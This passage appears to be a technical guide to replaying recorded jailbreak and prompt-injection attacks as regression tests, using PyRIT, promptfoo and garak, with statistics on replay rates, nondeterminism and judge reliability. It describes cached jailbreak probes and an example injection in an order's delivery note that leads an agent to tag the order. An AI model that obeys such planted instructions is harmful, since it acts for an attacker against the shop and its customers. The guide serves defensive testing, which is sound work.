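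The tester should label variants of the same attack as a group rather than delete them automatically, because a fix may block one wording and miss another. Without the labels, a large group can dominate the results. Suppose a replay set has 50 prompts from one template and ten unrelated attacks, and all 60 succeed. If the developers then block the template, the success rate falls from 100% to 17%, although ten of the 11 kinds of attack still work. The tester could avoid this by replaying one or two prompts per template, or by averaging the success rate within each group before averaging across groups.

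### Configuration data and failed prompts

The tester now attaches the saved details of the original test to each prompt. A run identifier is enough if it leads to a complete record. Without that record, the shop couldn't tell whether attack text 17 had stopped working because of a new system prompt or a lower temperature.

The set should also include some prompts that failed in the first scan. A replay of only successful prompts can show that an attack has stopped working, but not that an update has made a previously harmless one effective. The shop could add six of its 17 unsuccessful prompts, chosen at random from the same probes and marked as a comparison group. These also help in interpreting the results, because prompts chosen for their success tend to do worse the second time by chance alone.

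The comparison group of failed attacks needs the same second judgement as the hits. Otherwise, it may include successes that the first judge missed, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. The tester should report each group's success rate separately, since a combined rate would depend on how many failures the tester chose to add.

### How the selection rule changes the set

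The simplest rule is to keep every prompt with at least one hit. This preserves rare successes, but it also collects the judge's mistakes. With a false positive rate of 5% and ten generations per prompt, a prompt that never works has a 40% chance of producing at least one false hit, assuming that the errors are independent:

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Requiring at least three hits in ten would reduce that chance to about 1%. The shop would then keep attack texts 17 and 9 and drop attack text 12. In practice, repetition filters out fewer mistakes than this calculation suggests, because if the target gives much the same reply every time, the judge may misclassify all ten replies.

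The stricter rule also removes attacks that work only occasionally. garak argues that a jailbreak that succeeds once in five replies still works, because an attacker can keep trying. Even with a perfect judge, the three-in-ten rule would exclude such an attack about 68% of the time. The rule suits a quick regression test, where the shop wants prompts that reliably showed the old weakness. For security testing, it is better to keep the rare hits and have a person confirm them.

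Selecting a fixed number of successful attacks per category keeps the scanner's largest collections from making up most of the set. In Brokman and colleagues' test, garak had 2,852 prompts that exploited biases or text continuation and 41 gradient-based prompts. Their reported success rates on Command-R were 23% and 48%, respectively. If those were shares of prompts, keeping every hit would give about 656 attacks of the first type and 20 gradient-based ones. Taking 20 of each would balance the set, but each gradient-based attack would then count for much more in the overall success rate than it did in the scan.

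This rule can also hide important differences within a category. Twenty random hits give a fair picture of the category's successes, while the 20 with the highest scores may all come from one template. If a category has only three confirmed hits, the tester should leave it at three rather than add doubtful ones. The replay set's record should include the rule used and the number of candidates each step removed.

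### Storing harmful prompts and responses

A finished replay set lists attacks that have worked on a real system, so the team should protect it like any other record of unfixed security flaws. The replay works only with the exact prompts. The team can encrypt them, limit access to the people who run the tests and log who opens the files. Public reports and bug trackers can refer to each attack by an identifier, such as "attack text 17", and a short description.

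Responses can be more dangerous than prompts, because a brief request may have produced detailed harmful instructions, personal data or part of the operator's private system prompt. Deleting the responses would reduce the risk, but the team could not judge them again if it found a fault in the original judge. A reasonable compromise is to store the responses separately from the prompts, with tighter access and a date for reviewing whether the team still needs them.

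If the judge is a hosted language model, its provider receives every response it judges, so the shop should check how long the provider keeps this data and whether it allows this kind of testing. Running the judge on the shop's own computers avoids sending the responses to anyone else. Human reviewers should know what kind of material to expect and be able to decline it, and the software can hide each response until the reviewer chooses to open it.

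Some responses can also interfere with the software that handles them. Antivirus programs may quarantine a log that contains test signatures such as the EICAR string. garak's cross-site scripting tests can produce web code, and its ANSI escape tests can produce control codes that change what a terminal displays. The shop should show responses as plain text with control codes disabled, and never run code in them. It should also keep the files out of shared document collections, especially any that its chatbot searches for answers, because the chatbot could retrieve a stored prompt injection and follow it.

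## How is a stored attack sent again?

How to resend a stored attack depends on the scanner. PyRIT retrieves prompts from its database and promptfoo reruns an existing test file, but garak has no command that replays a hit log, so the tester has to write a short probe. Single messages are easy to resend with all three. Conversations are harder because the target's new answers may not match the old ones. Attacks on agents, which use tools and act on a user's behalf, are harder still because the tester must also restore everything the agent could read or change.

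### Resending prompts by label in PyRIT

A tester can use PyRIT's labels to find stored prompts, and Microsoft's *Memory Labels and Advanced Memory Queries* includes sample code for sending them again. For the shop's chatbot, the tester would:

1. Run the original attacks with a label, such as `shop-scan-1`.
2. Ask PyRIT's memory for every message piece with that label. The result includes the chatbot's answers.
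3. Keep the pieces whose role is "user", which are the prompts.
4. Send each prompt as a new attack, either to the same chatbot or to another target.
5. Judge the new answers with the scorer from the original scan.

Microsoft's sample retrieves each prompt's `original_value` and encodes it in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. To replay a prompt unchanged, the tester should instead retrieve `converted_value` and switch off the converters, which would otherwise encode the text a second time.

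The sample also gives the resent prompts the same label as the originals, so the next search would return both. A tester who repeated this weekly would send twice as many prompts as the week before. Giving each replay its own label avoids this. PyRIT can also filter by target or converter along with the label, which would separate the original prompts from later copies.

To resend only the hits in a labelled batch, the tester can retrieve the scores from one scorer and keep the prompts whose answers it flagged. This works only if the scorer is reliable. Microsoft's demonstration includes a deliberately bad scorer that searches for the word "assist" and flags two polite refusals.

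### Rerunning, retrying and regenerating tests in promptfoo

The command `promptfoo redteam run` generates several hundred attacks, saves them in `redteam.yaml` and sends them to the target, as Promptfoo's *Getting started* explains. The command `promptfoo redteam eval` sends the saved attacks without generating new ones. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* recommends `redteam eval` for measuring drift, a change in the model's behaviour over time, because new attacks introduce "variation that can mask or simulate drift". Adding `--force` to `redteam run` replaces the saved attacks with new ones.

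`redteam run` and `redteam eval` are easy to confuse. Promptfoo's sample script for a daily drift check calls `redteam run`, so a team that copied it could be comparing different attacks from one day to the next. The script also downloads the latest version of promptfoo each time, which could change the grader. Using `redteam eval` with a fixed version of promptfoo is safer.

A rerun sends every test in the file, including those the target passed. To send only the attacks that worked, the tester can run `promptfoo eval` with the `--filter-failing` option and the path or ID of an earlier evaluation. The option selects the tests that the target failed in that evaluation.

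The shop could also write attack text 17 into an ordinary promptfoo configuration as a permanent test:

```yaml
tests:
  - vars:
      query: '[attack text 17] Print the marker word.'
    assert:
      - type: not-contains
        value: 'MARIGOLD'
```

This test fails whenever the attack succeeds. For larger sets, Promptfoo accepts a CSV or JSON file of the tester's own prompts, so the shop could import hits from garak. The shop should leave out any strategies that would rewrite those prompts.

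The retry strategy mixes old attacks with new ones. If the shop asks for five tests per plugin, Promptfoo keeps the five "most relevant" from the combined list, though it doesn't state a formula for relevance. It then passes them to later strategies, such as a jailbreak, which may build new attacks on them. Retry is a good way to look for old weaknesses during a new scan, but the set of tests can change each time, so success rates from different scans aren't directly comparable.

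The target's label also matters, because the retry strategy uses it to find past failures. Promptfoo's sample configuration uses the label `my-chatbot-v1`, which a developer might change to `my-chatbot-v2` after an update. The strategy would then find no past failures, just when the developer wanted to check for them. The strategy also reads only the local database, so a build server that starts from a clean machine would have nothing to retry.

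### Replaying a hit log in garak

Garak's 0.17.2 pre-release has no option to resend the attacks in a hit log. It does have options to set the number of generations, the random seed and the hit threshold. The `--report` option reads an earlier report, but only to convert it into AVID's format.

The solution is a custom probe. According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, the author of a simple probe ideally only has to fill in a list of prompts, and garak's existing code sends them. A replay probe for the shop could look like this:

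```python
import garak.probes

class MarkerReplay(garak.probes.Probe):
    """Resend recorded attacks on the shop's chatbot"""
    lang = "en"
    active = False
    goal = "print the marker word"
    primary_detector = "shop.MarkerSearch"
    prompts = [
        "[attack text 9] Print the marker word.",
        "[attack text 12] Print the marker word.",
        "[attack text 17] Print the marker word.",
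    ]
```

Setting `active` to `False` keeps the probe out of default scans. The `primary_detector` line matters more. If a tester leaves it out, garak falls back to a detector called `always.Fail`, which could make every attack in the report appear to have worked.

The tester should also switch off garak's buffs, because the logged prompts already include any buffs from the first scan and garak applies buffs to custom probes too. The six comparison prompts that failed in the first scan should go in their own probe, since garak scores each probe separately.

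garak has another place for user-supplied text, but it doesn't suit this job. garak's *payloads* describes payloads as items to insert into prompts, so they are usually fragments of attacks. A payload file in the user's own data folder overrides the one that comes with garak. Two computers with the same version of garak could therefore send different prompts, and a team that replays a scan should archive that folder too.

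### Probes that come with precomputed attacks

An ordinary garak scan may already replay other people's results. Default scans omit garak's live TAP search, in which one model writes attacks and another rates them, but include the cached version, `TAPCached`. NVIDIA's *Probe Reference* also marks `AutoDANCached` as a default probe, and a sample setup in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* includes `TAPCached`, `AutoDANCached` and `GCGCached`.

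garak's `AdaptiveAttacks` probe is also static, despite its name. It draws on a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who used random search to find suffixes, short strings that make a model more likely to comply when they follow a request. The probe does no searching. It combines a paraphrase of the paper's prompt template with a few suffixes from published results, so even its wording differs from that of the original attacks. A suffix that worked with the original template may not work with the paraphrase.

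Precomputed attacks take few resources to send, but their results are hard to interpret. garak's documentation lists a success rate of more than 80% for TAP against models including GPT-4 Turbo, but that figure comes from live searches, which adjusted their prompts to the target. The cached prompts could do much worse. garak's descriptions of `TAPCached` and `AdaptiveAttacks` don't include a success rate for the stored text on its source model, so the tester has no earlier figure to compare with the new one.

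A tester could also use `TAPCached` as a shortcut for their own replay, because its `prompts_filename` setting controls which file it reads. But its default detector only checks whether refusal phrases are missing, so the shop would have to select its own search for MARIGOLD. It should also check that prompts with line breaks stay intact when saved to a text file.

### From one message to a conversation

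The tester should send a single-message attack in a new session for each generation. If the shop's chatbot remembers customers between visits, the tester should also use a new test account each time, or the first attempt could influence the second.

PyRIT's label procedure works less well for attacks that span several messages, because Microsoft's sample sends each stored user message as a separate attack. A conversation with three user messages would become three unrelated requests, and the third might refer to an answer that the target never gave.

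One way to replay an attack that spans several messages is to send the stored user messages in order and let the target write its own answers. promptfoo supports this with "multi-step intents", which are lists of messages in a JSON file. However, the stored messages may not fit the target's new answers. Suppose the first message in a recorded attack got the shop's chatbot to write a numbered list, and the second asked about item four. If the new version writes only three items, the attack fails. That doesn't mean the chatbot has become more secure, since an attacker would have asked about item three instead.

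The tester can record whether each answer contained what the next message needed. Suppose the shop replays this conversation ten times, the list has a fourth item in six of the runs, and three of those six end with the marker word. The recorded script succeeded in 30% of all runs, and in 50% of the runs where it still made sense. The 30% measures how often this exact script still works. The 50% helps explain the failures, but it leaves out any run where the chatbot avoided the attack by refusing the first request.

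Another way to replay a multi-turn attack is to insert the source model's old answers between the user's messages. Each later message then fits the answer before it, but the target is continuing a conversation that another model began. The source model may have agreed to something that the target would have refused at the start, so the replay may skip the target's best chance to stop the attack. The old answers may also be in a style that is unusual for the target, which could make the attack less effective.

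Whether inserting answers is a realistic threat depends on the application. A customer who can only type into the shop's chat window can't write the chatbot's side of the conversation, but someone with access to an interface that accepts a full message history might be able to. The shop should report the two methods separately, because a success with inserted answers doesn't show that a customer could get the same result.

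### Replaying an attack on an agent

Suppose the shop upgrades its chatbot to an agent that can read and edit orders. In a test, someone puts attack text 21 in the delivery note of order 1001. The text contains an instruction to add the tag MARIGOLD to the order. The agent reads the note while answering an ordinary question and adds the tag. The attack has succeeded even if the agent never mentions the tag to the customer.

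To replay this attack, the tester must put the note back in the same order and ask the same question. The agent also needs the same tools and permission to edit orders. If a new search system no longer returns order 1001 to the agent, the attack text never reaches the model. If the developers have made orders read-only, the agent may still try to add the tag and fail. The log should therefore record whether the agent read the note, whether it tried to act on it and whether the order changed.

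The tester must also undo the effects of each run. If the tag from the first run is still on the order, a check for MARIGOLD will report a success in every later run, whatever the agent does.

Tool results can be recorded and replayed instead of restoring the whole environment. This takes fewer resources and keeps the data constant, but it works only while the agent makes the same requests as before. If the new version of the agent searches by customer name and the old one searched by order number, the recording won't contain a matching result.

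In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, a framework for this kind of test. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents it as a way to turn red-team findings and incidents into repeatable tests. The tests can run in continuous integration (CI), the automated checks that developers run when they change code. RAMPART builds on PyRIT and connects to the agent through an adapter. Its tests evaluate "observable outcomes", according to Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the founder of Microsoft's AI Red Team, in Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. For the shop, that outcome would be the tag on the order.

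RAMPART can use a language model to write attacks, and each call to its generator may produce different text. The generator doesn't save that text, so the developer has to add a step that does. Microsoft's *API Reference* describes a separate store that saves a collection of attacks to disk, with a record of where it came from, so later runs can load the same text. The shop would still need to reset its test orders and permissions before each run.

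### What to hold fixed

Gupta, of the security firm SpecterOps, has built a tool for repeating jailbreak tests. *Jailbreaker* (Gupta, 2026) lists accidental changes to the target's configuration and the lack of a baseline among the common problems with manual testing. The table shows what a tester needs to control and when a change is legitimate.

| Condition | What to hold fixed | When to change it |
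|---|---|---|
| Prompt bytes | Every character, including spaces, capitals and line breaks | Never, because new wording makes a new attack |
| Encoding | The recorded encoding, with no extra buff or converter | In a separate test of the plain text or another encoding |
| Chat template | The correct template for the model | When the new target requires its own template |
| System prompt | The full text, including any names or dates the application inserts | To test a new system prompt |
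| Model and sampling | Model version, temperature, response limit and seed | To test a new model or setting |
| Filters | Versions, rules and thresholds | To test a new filter |
| Conversation | The method, with either new answers or inserted ones | In a separate test |
| Agent's environment | Documents, tools, permissions and starting data | To test a new tool or restriction |
| Judge | Software version, instructions and threshold | Only if the new judge also scores the old responses |
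| Generations | The same number for each prompt | Only if the analysis accounts for the difference |

The bytes of a stored prompt can change without anyone meaning to edit it. A spreadsheet may replace straight quotation marks with curly ones, and a text editor may remove spaces at the end of a line. The tester can catch this by hashing the text just before sending it and comparing the result with the hash in the replay set.

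Chat templates mostly concern people who run open-weight models themselves, since a vendor's service normally applies the template. The template's markers, which separate the user's message from the system prompt, differ between models, so a replay on a new model needs that model's markers. If the stored text already includes the old markers, the tester's software may add a second set. Template errors were among the bugs that AdversariaLLM's developers fixed in existing tools, and such an error could easily be mistaken for a difference in security.

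The judge also needs attention, because a language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same text. Promptfoo describes the results of custom tests as deterministic, but two of the four tests in its example use a language model to judge the answer.

The number of generations affects any measure that counts a prompt as successful after one hit. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one hit in ten generations, but a 41% chance in five. Halving the number of generations would make the target look safer even if nothing else changed.

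The tester should also send the request without the attack. *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* in garak, which the garak project described as experimental in July 2026, uses such a baseline to check whether an attack makes any difference. For the shop, the tester would send "Print the marker word" on its own. If the chatbot complies, attack text 17 isn't needed to cause the breach, so replaying it reveals little about the attack.

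Ideally, the shop changes one condition at a time. If it installs a new model and a new system prompt in the same week and attack text 17 stops working, the shop can't tell from the replay which change was responsible. Testing the old model with the new system prompt, and the new model with the old one, would help separate the two effects.

### Recording errors, empty answers and blocked prompts

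A replay can end without a usable answer because the connection fails, the vendor limits the number of requests, or a filter blocks the prompt or the response. These events should have separate codes in the log because they mean different things.

Suppose the shop replays its three successful prompts with ten generations each. It gets four hits, 12 ordinary failures, nine filter blocks, three connection errors and two empty answers. If the target is the whole chatbot, a block is a successful defence, so the attack success rate is 16% (4/25). The connection errors and unexplained empty answers don't belong in that total. Counting them as failed attacks would lower the rate to 13% (4/30), and the chatbot would seem more secure whenever the internet connection got worse.

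Leaving out the blocked attempts would raise the rate to 25% (4/16), but that isn't the attack success rate for the model without its filter. Many of the blocked attempts might have succeeded without the filter, or none. To measure the model by itself, the shop would have to switch off the filter in a test environment and run the replay again.

It also helps to record whether a block came from an input filter or an output filter, because the user sees the same error message in both cases. An input filter stops the prompt before the model receives it. An output filter acts after the model has answered, so a block there may mean that the model complied with the attack.

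Automatic labels can be misleading. In Microsoft's resending example, PyRIT logs "No response received on attempt 1 (likely filtered)", but no filter was involved. The new target only prints each prompt and returns no answer. Empty answers should be recorded separately until someone finds the cause.

If garak can't score any of the responses, its report shows 0 out of 0 and the number of unscoreable responses. garak also leaves a prompt out of its hit@5 figure if fewer than five generations have scores, so the shop should check that errors haven't removed an important attack from the results.

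In promptfoo, the `--filter-errors-only` option repeats only the tests that ended in errors. A sensible rule is to retry connection errors a fixed number of times and never retry a prompt that received an answer, because otherwise some attacks get extra chances to succeed.

### How often to rerun and when to regenerate

Promptfoo recommends running the existing tests daily and generating new ones weekly or monthly. The daily rerun shows whether the target's response to known attacks has changed. New tests can reveal weaknesses that the stored set doesn't cover, including weaknesses to newer kinds of attack.

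Developers can also run the tests whenever they change the code, as RAMPART allows. A scheduled rerun covers cases where a vendor updates its model while the shop's own code stays the same. With three successful prompts, six comparison prompts and ten generations per prompt, the rerun would take 90 calls to the chatbot, compared with 200 for the original scan.

When the shop generates new tests, it should also rerun the old set on the same day and report the two results separately. If the old attacks still succeed 10% of the time and the new ones succeed 30% of the time, the scanner has probably found more effective attacks. A single combined rate would make it look as if the chatbot had become weaker. After checking the new hits, the tester can add them to the daily set as a dated batch, so that later comparisons can still use the original prompts alone. Attacks that have stopped working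 should stay in the set too, so that the regression test can detect if they start working again.

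## Why do recorded attacks fail when replayed on the same model?

A recorded attack can fail on replay even when the target hasn't changed. The model samples its answers, so each prompt succeeds with some probability, and one hit shows only that this probability isn't zero. A hit log contains the prompts that worked during the scan, some of them by luck. As a group, they will succeed less often when replayed, an effect called regression to the mean.

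*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) gives the example of a jailbreak prompt that worked in only five of ten attempts on the model it was built for, although the attack method had a published success rate of 80%. Changes to the model, its settings or the judge can also make a recorded attack fail, but a tester should work out the effect of chance first, because it affects every replay.

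### How often a hit repeats

Suppose a scan contains 1,000 prompts, of which 900 are weak attacks that each succeed 2% of the time and 100 are strong attacks that each succeed 60% of the time. The tester doesn't know which are which. The scanner sends each prompt once, and the judge makes no mistakes. The tester then replays every hit once on the same model with the same settings.

| | Prompts | Chance of success | Expected hits in the scan | Expected hits in the replay |
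|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attacks | 900 | 2% | 18 | 0.4 |
| Strong attacks | 100 | 60% | 60 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 78 | 36.4 |

The expected replay rate is about 47% (36.4/78), but chance could easily move the result of a single replay anywhere between about 35% and 58%. A tester who expected 100% would report that the target now resists more than half of the attacks, although it is just as vulnerable as before.

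The same calculation works for any mixture of prompts. If prompt $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the scan should produce $\sum p_i$ hits. To succeed in the replay, a prompt has to work twice, once to enter the set and once when the tester sends it again. If the two attempts are independent, the probability of that is $p_i^2$, so:

$$\text{expected replay rate} \approx \frac{\sum p_i^2}{\sum p_i} = \frac{\text{mean of } p^2}{\text{mean of } p} = \frac{0.03636}{0.078} \approx 0.47$$

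Monteuuis and colleagues use the same model for longer runs. If $p$ is a prompt's chance of succeeding on each attempt, the expected share of prompts that succeed in all $k$ attempts is the mean of $p^k$ across prompts.

The replay rate depends on how much the prompts differ in how often they work, which the scan's overall success rate doesn't show. If 20 of 100 prompts always work and the rest never do, the scan's success rate is 20% and every hit repeats. If all 100 prompts work 20% of the time, the success rate is still 20%, but only about a fifth of the hits repeat.

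Temperature can change how successes are spread across requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and sampled 49 responses per request under each of 49 settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. The researchers didn't test replay, but hits from a high-temperature scan should repeat less often.

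Conversely, some prompts that failed in the scan succeed when replayed. In the example, 922 prompts fail, and 40 of them are strong attacks that failed by chance. If the tester sends all 922 again, about 42 succeed. Adding the 36 hits that repeat gives 78, the same total as in the original scan. If the old hits succeed less often in a replay and the comparison group of old failures succeeds more often, the target may not have changed.

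One failed replay is also a poor reason to delete an attack. About 42 of the 78 hits fail when replayed, and 24 of those are strong attacks that work 60% of the time.

The drop caused by selection happens only once. If the tester replays the same 78 prompts every day, the expected rate stays at 47% because the tester doesn't select again. If the rate on a fixed set keeps falling, something else must be the cause.

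Sampling more generations in the scan doesn't remove the effect. Suppose the scanner sends each prompt five times and the tester keeps any prompt with at least one hit. The tester keeps about 99 of the 100 strong attacks, but also about 86 weak ones, because each weak attack has a 9.6% chance of at least one hit in five ($1 - 0.98^5$). That is almost five times as many weak attacks as with one generation per prompt. When the tester replays the resulting set of about 185 prompts, the expected success rate per generation is about 33%.

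A stricter rule for accepting attack prompts produces a set that replays more reliably. Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, before accepting a prompt. As a result, the share of prompts that later passed a test of ten consecutive verdicts rose by 12 to 30 percentage points.

### What hit@k measures

garak's hit@k figure estimates the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, averaged across prompts. If $c$ of a prompt's $n$ generations were hits, the estimate for that prompt is:

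$$\text{hit@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ generations that contain no hit. garak's formula is adapted from pass@k, which Chen and colleagues used in 2021 to measure how often a model writes working code.

If a prompt produces one hit in five generations, hit@1 is 0.2. Six of the ten possible pairs of generations contain no hit, so hit@2 is 0.4. The only possible group of five includes the hit, so hit@5 is 1. By default, garak reports only hit@1 and the value for the full number of generations, so a tester who wants hit@2 has to add it in the settings.

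When prompts are selected for replay because they had at least one hit in five attempts, they all have a hit@5 of 1 in the original scan. That value doesn't predict their hit@5 on replay. If a prompt's true success rate is 20%, five new attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success. For the set of 185 prompts, the expected hit@5 on replay is about 57%, even with no change in the target.

The right $k$ depends on how many chances the attacker gets:

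- **One attempt.** Someone who hides an instruction in an email that an assistant will read once has a single chance, so hit@1 is the relevant figure.
- **Several attempts.** If the shop locks an account after five suspicious messages, hit@5 describes an attacker with one account. An attacker with four accounts gets 20 attempts, and estimating hit@20 takes at least 20 generations per prompt.
- **Success every time.** Someone who builds a service on a jailbroken model needs the attack to work reliably. A prompt with a 60% chance of success has a 99% chance of working at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of working all five times.

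*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) separates these questions by sampling ten responses per prompt and recording the average and highest scores.

To estimate how many attempts an attacker would need, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Among the requests that a model complied with at least once, the median expected number of attempts before compliance was two. But Larsen used the same 20 responses to select these requests and to measure how often they worked, so the estimate has the selection problem described above. An estimate from new responses would probably be higher.

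### Silent updates and lost settings

Promptfoo's guide to drift lists a vendor's updates to a hosted model, fine-tuning, edited prompts and adjusted guardrails as possible causes of drift. Rerunning the attacks daily helps distinguish an update from the effect of selection, because selection lowers the success rate at the first replay, while an update can lower it on any day. If the rate stays near 47% for three weeks and then falls to 20% overnight, the tester should look for something that changed that night.

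Promptfoo's guide describes a falling attack success rate as a "security improvement" and lists better guardrails or a safer model as likely causes. That is a reasonable first interpretation when the tester reruns the whole test file. But the `--filter-failing` option reruns only the attacks that worked before, so the first replay will usually show a lower success rate even if security hasn't improved.

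Lost settings can have the same effect as a new model. For the shop, the most important setting is the system prompt, which contains the word MARIGOLD. If the tester replays attack text 17 without that prompt, the model can't reveal the word. The attack would fail every time, and the result would have nothing to do with security.

The effect of losing the temperature setting is harder to predict. When Monteuuis and colleagues raised the target's temperature from 0 to 1, attack success rates changed by up to 18 percentage points, rising in some cases and falling in others.

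### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest score, the same prompt can produce different answers because the scores can vary slightly between runs. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1.

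According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order in which numbers are added changes mainly because the load on the server varies. The server processes requests from many users in batches, and the software may add the numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

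The lab asked Qwen3-235B the same question 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used software that calculates the same way at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

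Most customers of a hosted model can't choose this software, and how much variation they see depends on the model. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at a temperature of zero. The rate of exact matches was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A different wording affects the result of a replay only if it changes the verdict. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared three small models' answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions. The automated safety label changed in 0.51% of cases. Kadadekar reviewed 63 of the apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were real, which implies a true rate of about 0.16%. Kadadekar then reran 55 cases in which the label had changed. The label changed again in 22 of them with the standard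 software and in none with software that ignores batch size.

Larsen's figures are much higher. At a temperature of zero, between 5% and 12% of his requests, depending on the model, received at least two different labels across five responses. At a temperature of 1.0, the range was about 13% to 24%. His test had more chances to detect a change because it used five responses and three labels (refusal, partial compliance and full compliance). Some of the changes also came from the judge.

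Both sets of figures are shares of all prompts, but a replay set contains only hits. In a scan of 1,000 prompts with 60 hits, one or two verdicts would change at Kadadekar's corrected rate. At Larsen's rates, 50 to 120 would change, which could be more than the number of hits. Larsen also found that requests a model complied with more often tended to have less stable labels, so the labels on hits may be less stable than average. The shop therefore can't assume that every hit recorded at a temperature of zero will repeat, and should measure the variation on its own system.

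Setting the random seed doesn't guarantee the same response when an attack is replayed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens, but preventing numerical differences requires software that gives the same result at every batch size. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these differences also matter at temperatures above zero, because they slightly change the probabilities from which the model samples.

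### When the judge gives a different verdict

Larsen tested how consistently a language-model judge labels identical responses, using requests for which a model had given the same response five times at a temperature of zero. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different labels to the identical responses for one of 643 requests to Llama 3.1 and nine of 154 to Qwen 2.5. It ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

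Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row from the judge, instead of one, lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate didn't fall when the judge's temperature was zero, so the researchers attribute the whole drop to randomness in the judge. Ten in a row is a demanding test, and a replay that judges each answer once would show a much smaller drop. Even so, setting the judge's temperature to zero removes much of the problem at no extra cost.

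Replacing the judge can have a larger effect. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models, and the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The judges all agreed on 928 responses, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that people had labelled as successful attacks. The judges therefore disagreed most about the responses that belong in a replay set.

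A recorded attack can fail on replay just because the threshold for success has changed. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only scores of 5 did. If a tester selected hits with the lower threshold and judged the replay with the higher one, more than two-thirds of the successes would disappear even if every response were identical.

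The tester can check for this by running the current judge on the stored responses from the original scan. If the verdicts have changed, the judge is at least part of the reason for the lower rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also storing the code that extracts the judge's score and the original scores before any rescaling, since a change to the extraction code or the rescaling can move a response across the threshold.

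### Two controls for a fair replay

The simplest way to remove the effect of selection is to choose the prompts with one batch of generations and measure them with another. In the 1,000-prompt example, the tester would use the first five generations to choose the 185 prompts, then immediately send each chosen prompt five more times. This takes 925 extra calls, and the result, about 33%, is the baseline for later replays.

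The 40% success rate of the shop's three prompts is probably too high for a baseline, because it comes from the same generations the shop used to choose them. Before changing anything, the shop should send each prompt ten more times. If nine of the 30 new attempts succeed, the baseline is 30%. Attack text 12, which worked only once in the original scan, may well fail all ten times.

The tester should also replay the set on the source model at the same time as on the new target, preferably alternating between them so that conditions are similar. Suppose the attacks succeed 10% of the time on the shop's new model. If they still succeed 30% of the time on the old model that day, the new model resists these attacks better. If the old model's rate has also dropped to 10%, the shop should suspect something that both tests share, such as the judge, a filter or the way the software sends the prompts.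 If the old model is hosted, the vendor may also have updated it.

The shop can run this control only while the old model is available. It can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but a vendor may withdraw a hosted one. If that happens, the shop will have only the stored baseline, and it will be harder to tell whether a lower rate comes from the new model or from an unnoticed change in the test.

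Neither control can detect a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the scan in the example also contained 50 prompts that always drew a harmless answer, which the judge always scored as a success. The log would then have 128 hits, and about 86 of them would repeat. The replay rate would rise from 47% to 67%, although none of the 50 added prompts had ever worked. Automated attacks can make this more likely, because a search that keeps whatever the judge scores as a success may find prompts that fool the judge instead of the target. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that some reported gains in attack success may come from exploiting judges' false positives. A person should therefore read a sample of the hits that repeat, including those scored as successes every time.

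## Do attacks found on one model work on others?

Some attacks found on one model work on others, but the rate depends on the models, the kind of attack and how researchers count a success. In one test described below, a stored attack worked every time on one model and never on seven others.

A tester can send the exact prompt to another model unchanged, and only this is a replay. The tester can also rerun the attack method on the new model, where it may write different prompts, or reuse an attacker model, which is trained to write attacks, to generate new ones. A method or an attacker model may succeed on the new model even if every prompt saved from its earlier runs would fail there.

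### Similar models tend to share weaknesses

Angell and colleagues sent the same 10,329 prompts to each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from an existing benchmark, StrongREJECT, and combined 33 jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests. Any of the models could serve as the source or the target of a transferred attack.

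Each model gave ten responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, and GPT-4o-mini scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A prompt's strength on the source model was the average score of its responses. A prompt succeeded on the target model if at least one response scored 0.5 or higher.

To measure how similar two models were, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. A model turns the text of a prompt into long lists of numbers called representations. For each prompt, the researchers took the last token's representation from a layer about four-fifths of the way through the model and found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. The more of these neighbours two models have in common, the more similar they are. The score is the Jaccard similarity of the two models' sets of neighbour pairs, which is the number of pairs found in both sets divided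 by the number found in at least one. If two models shared 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours, their score would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

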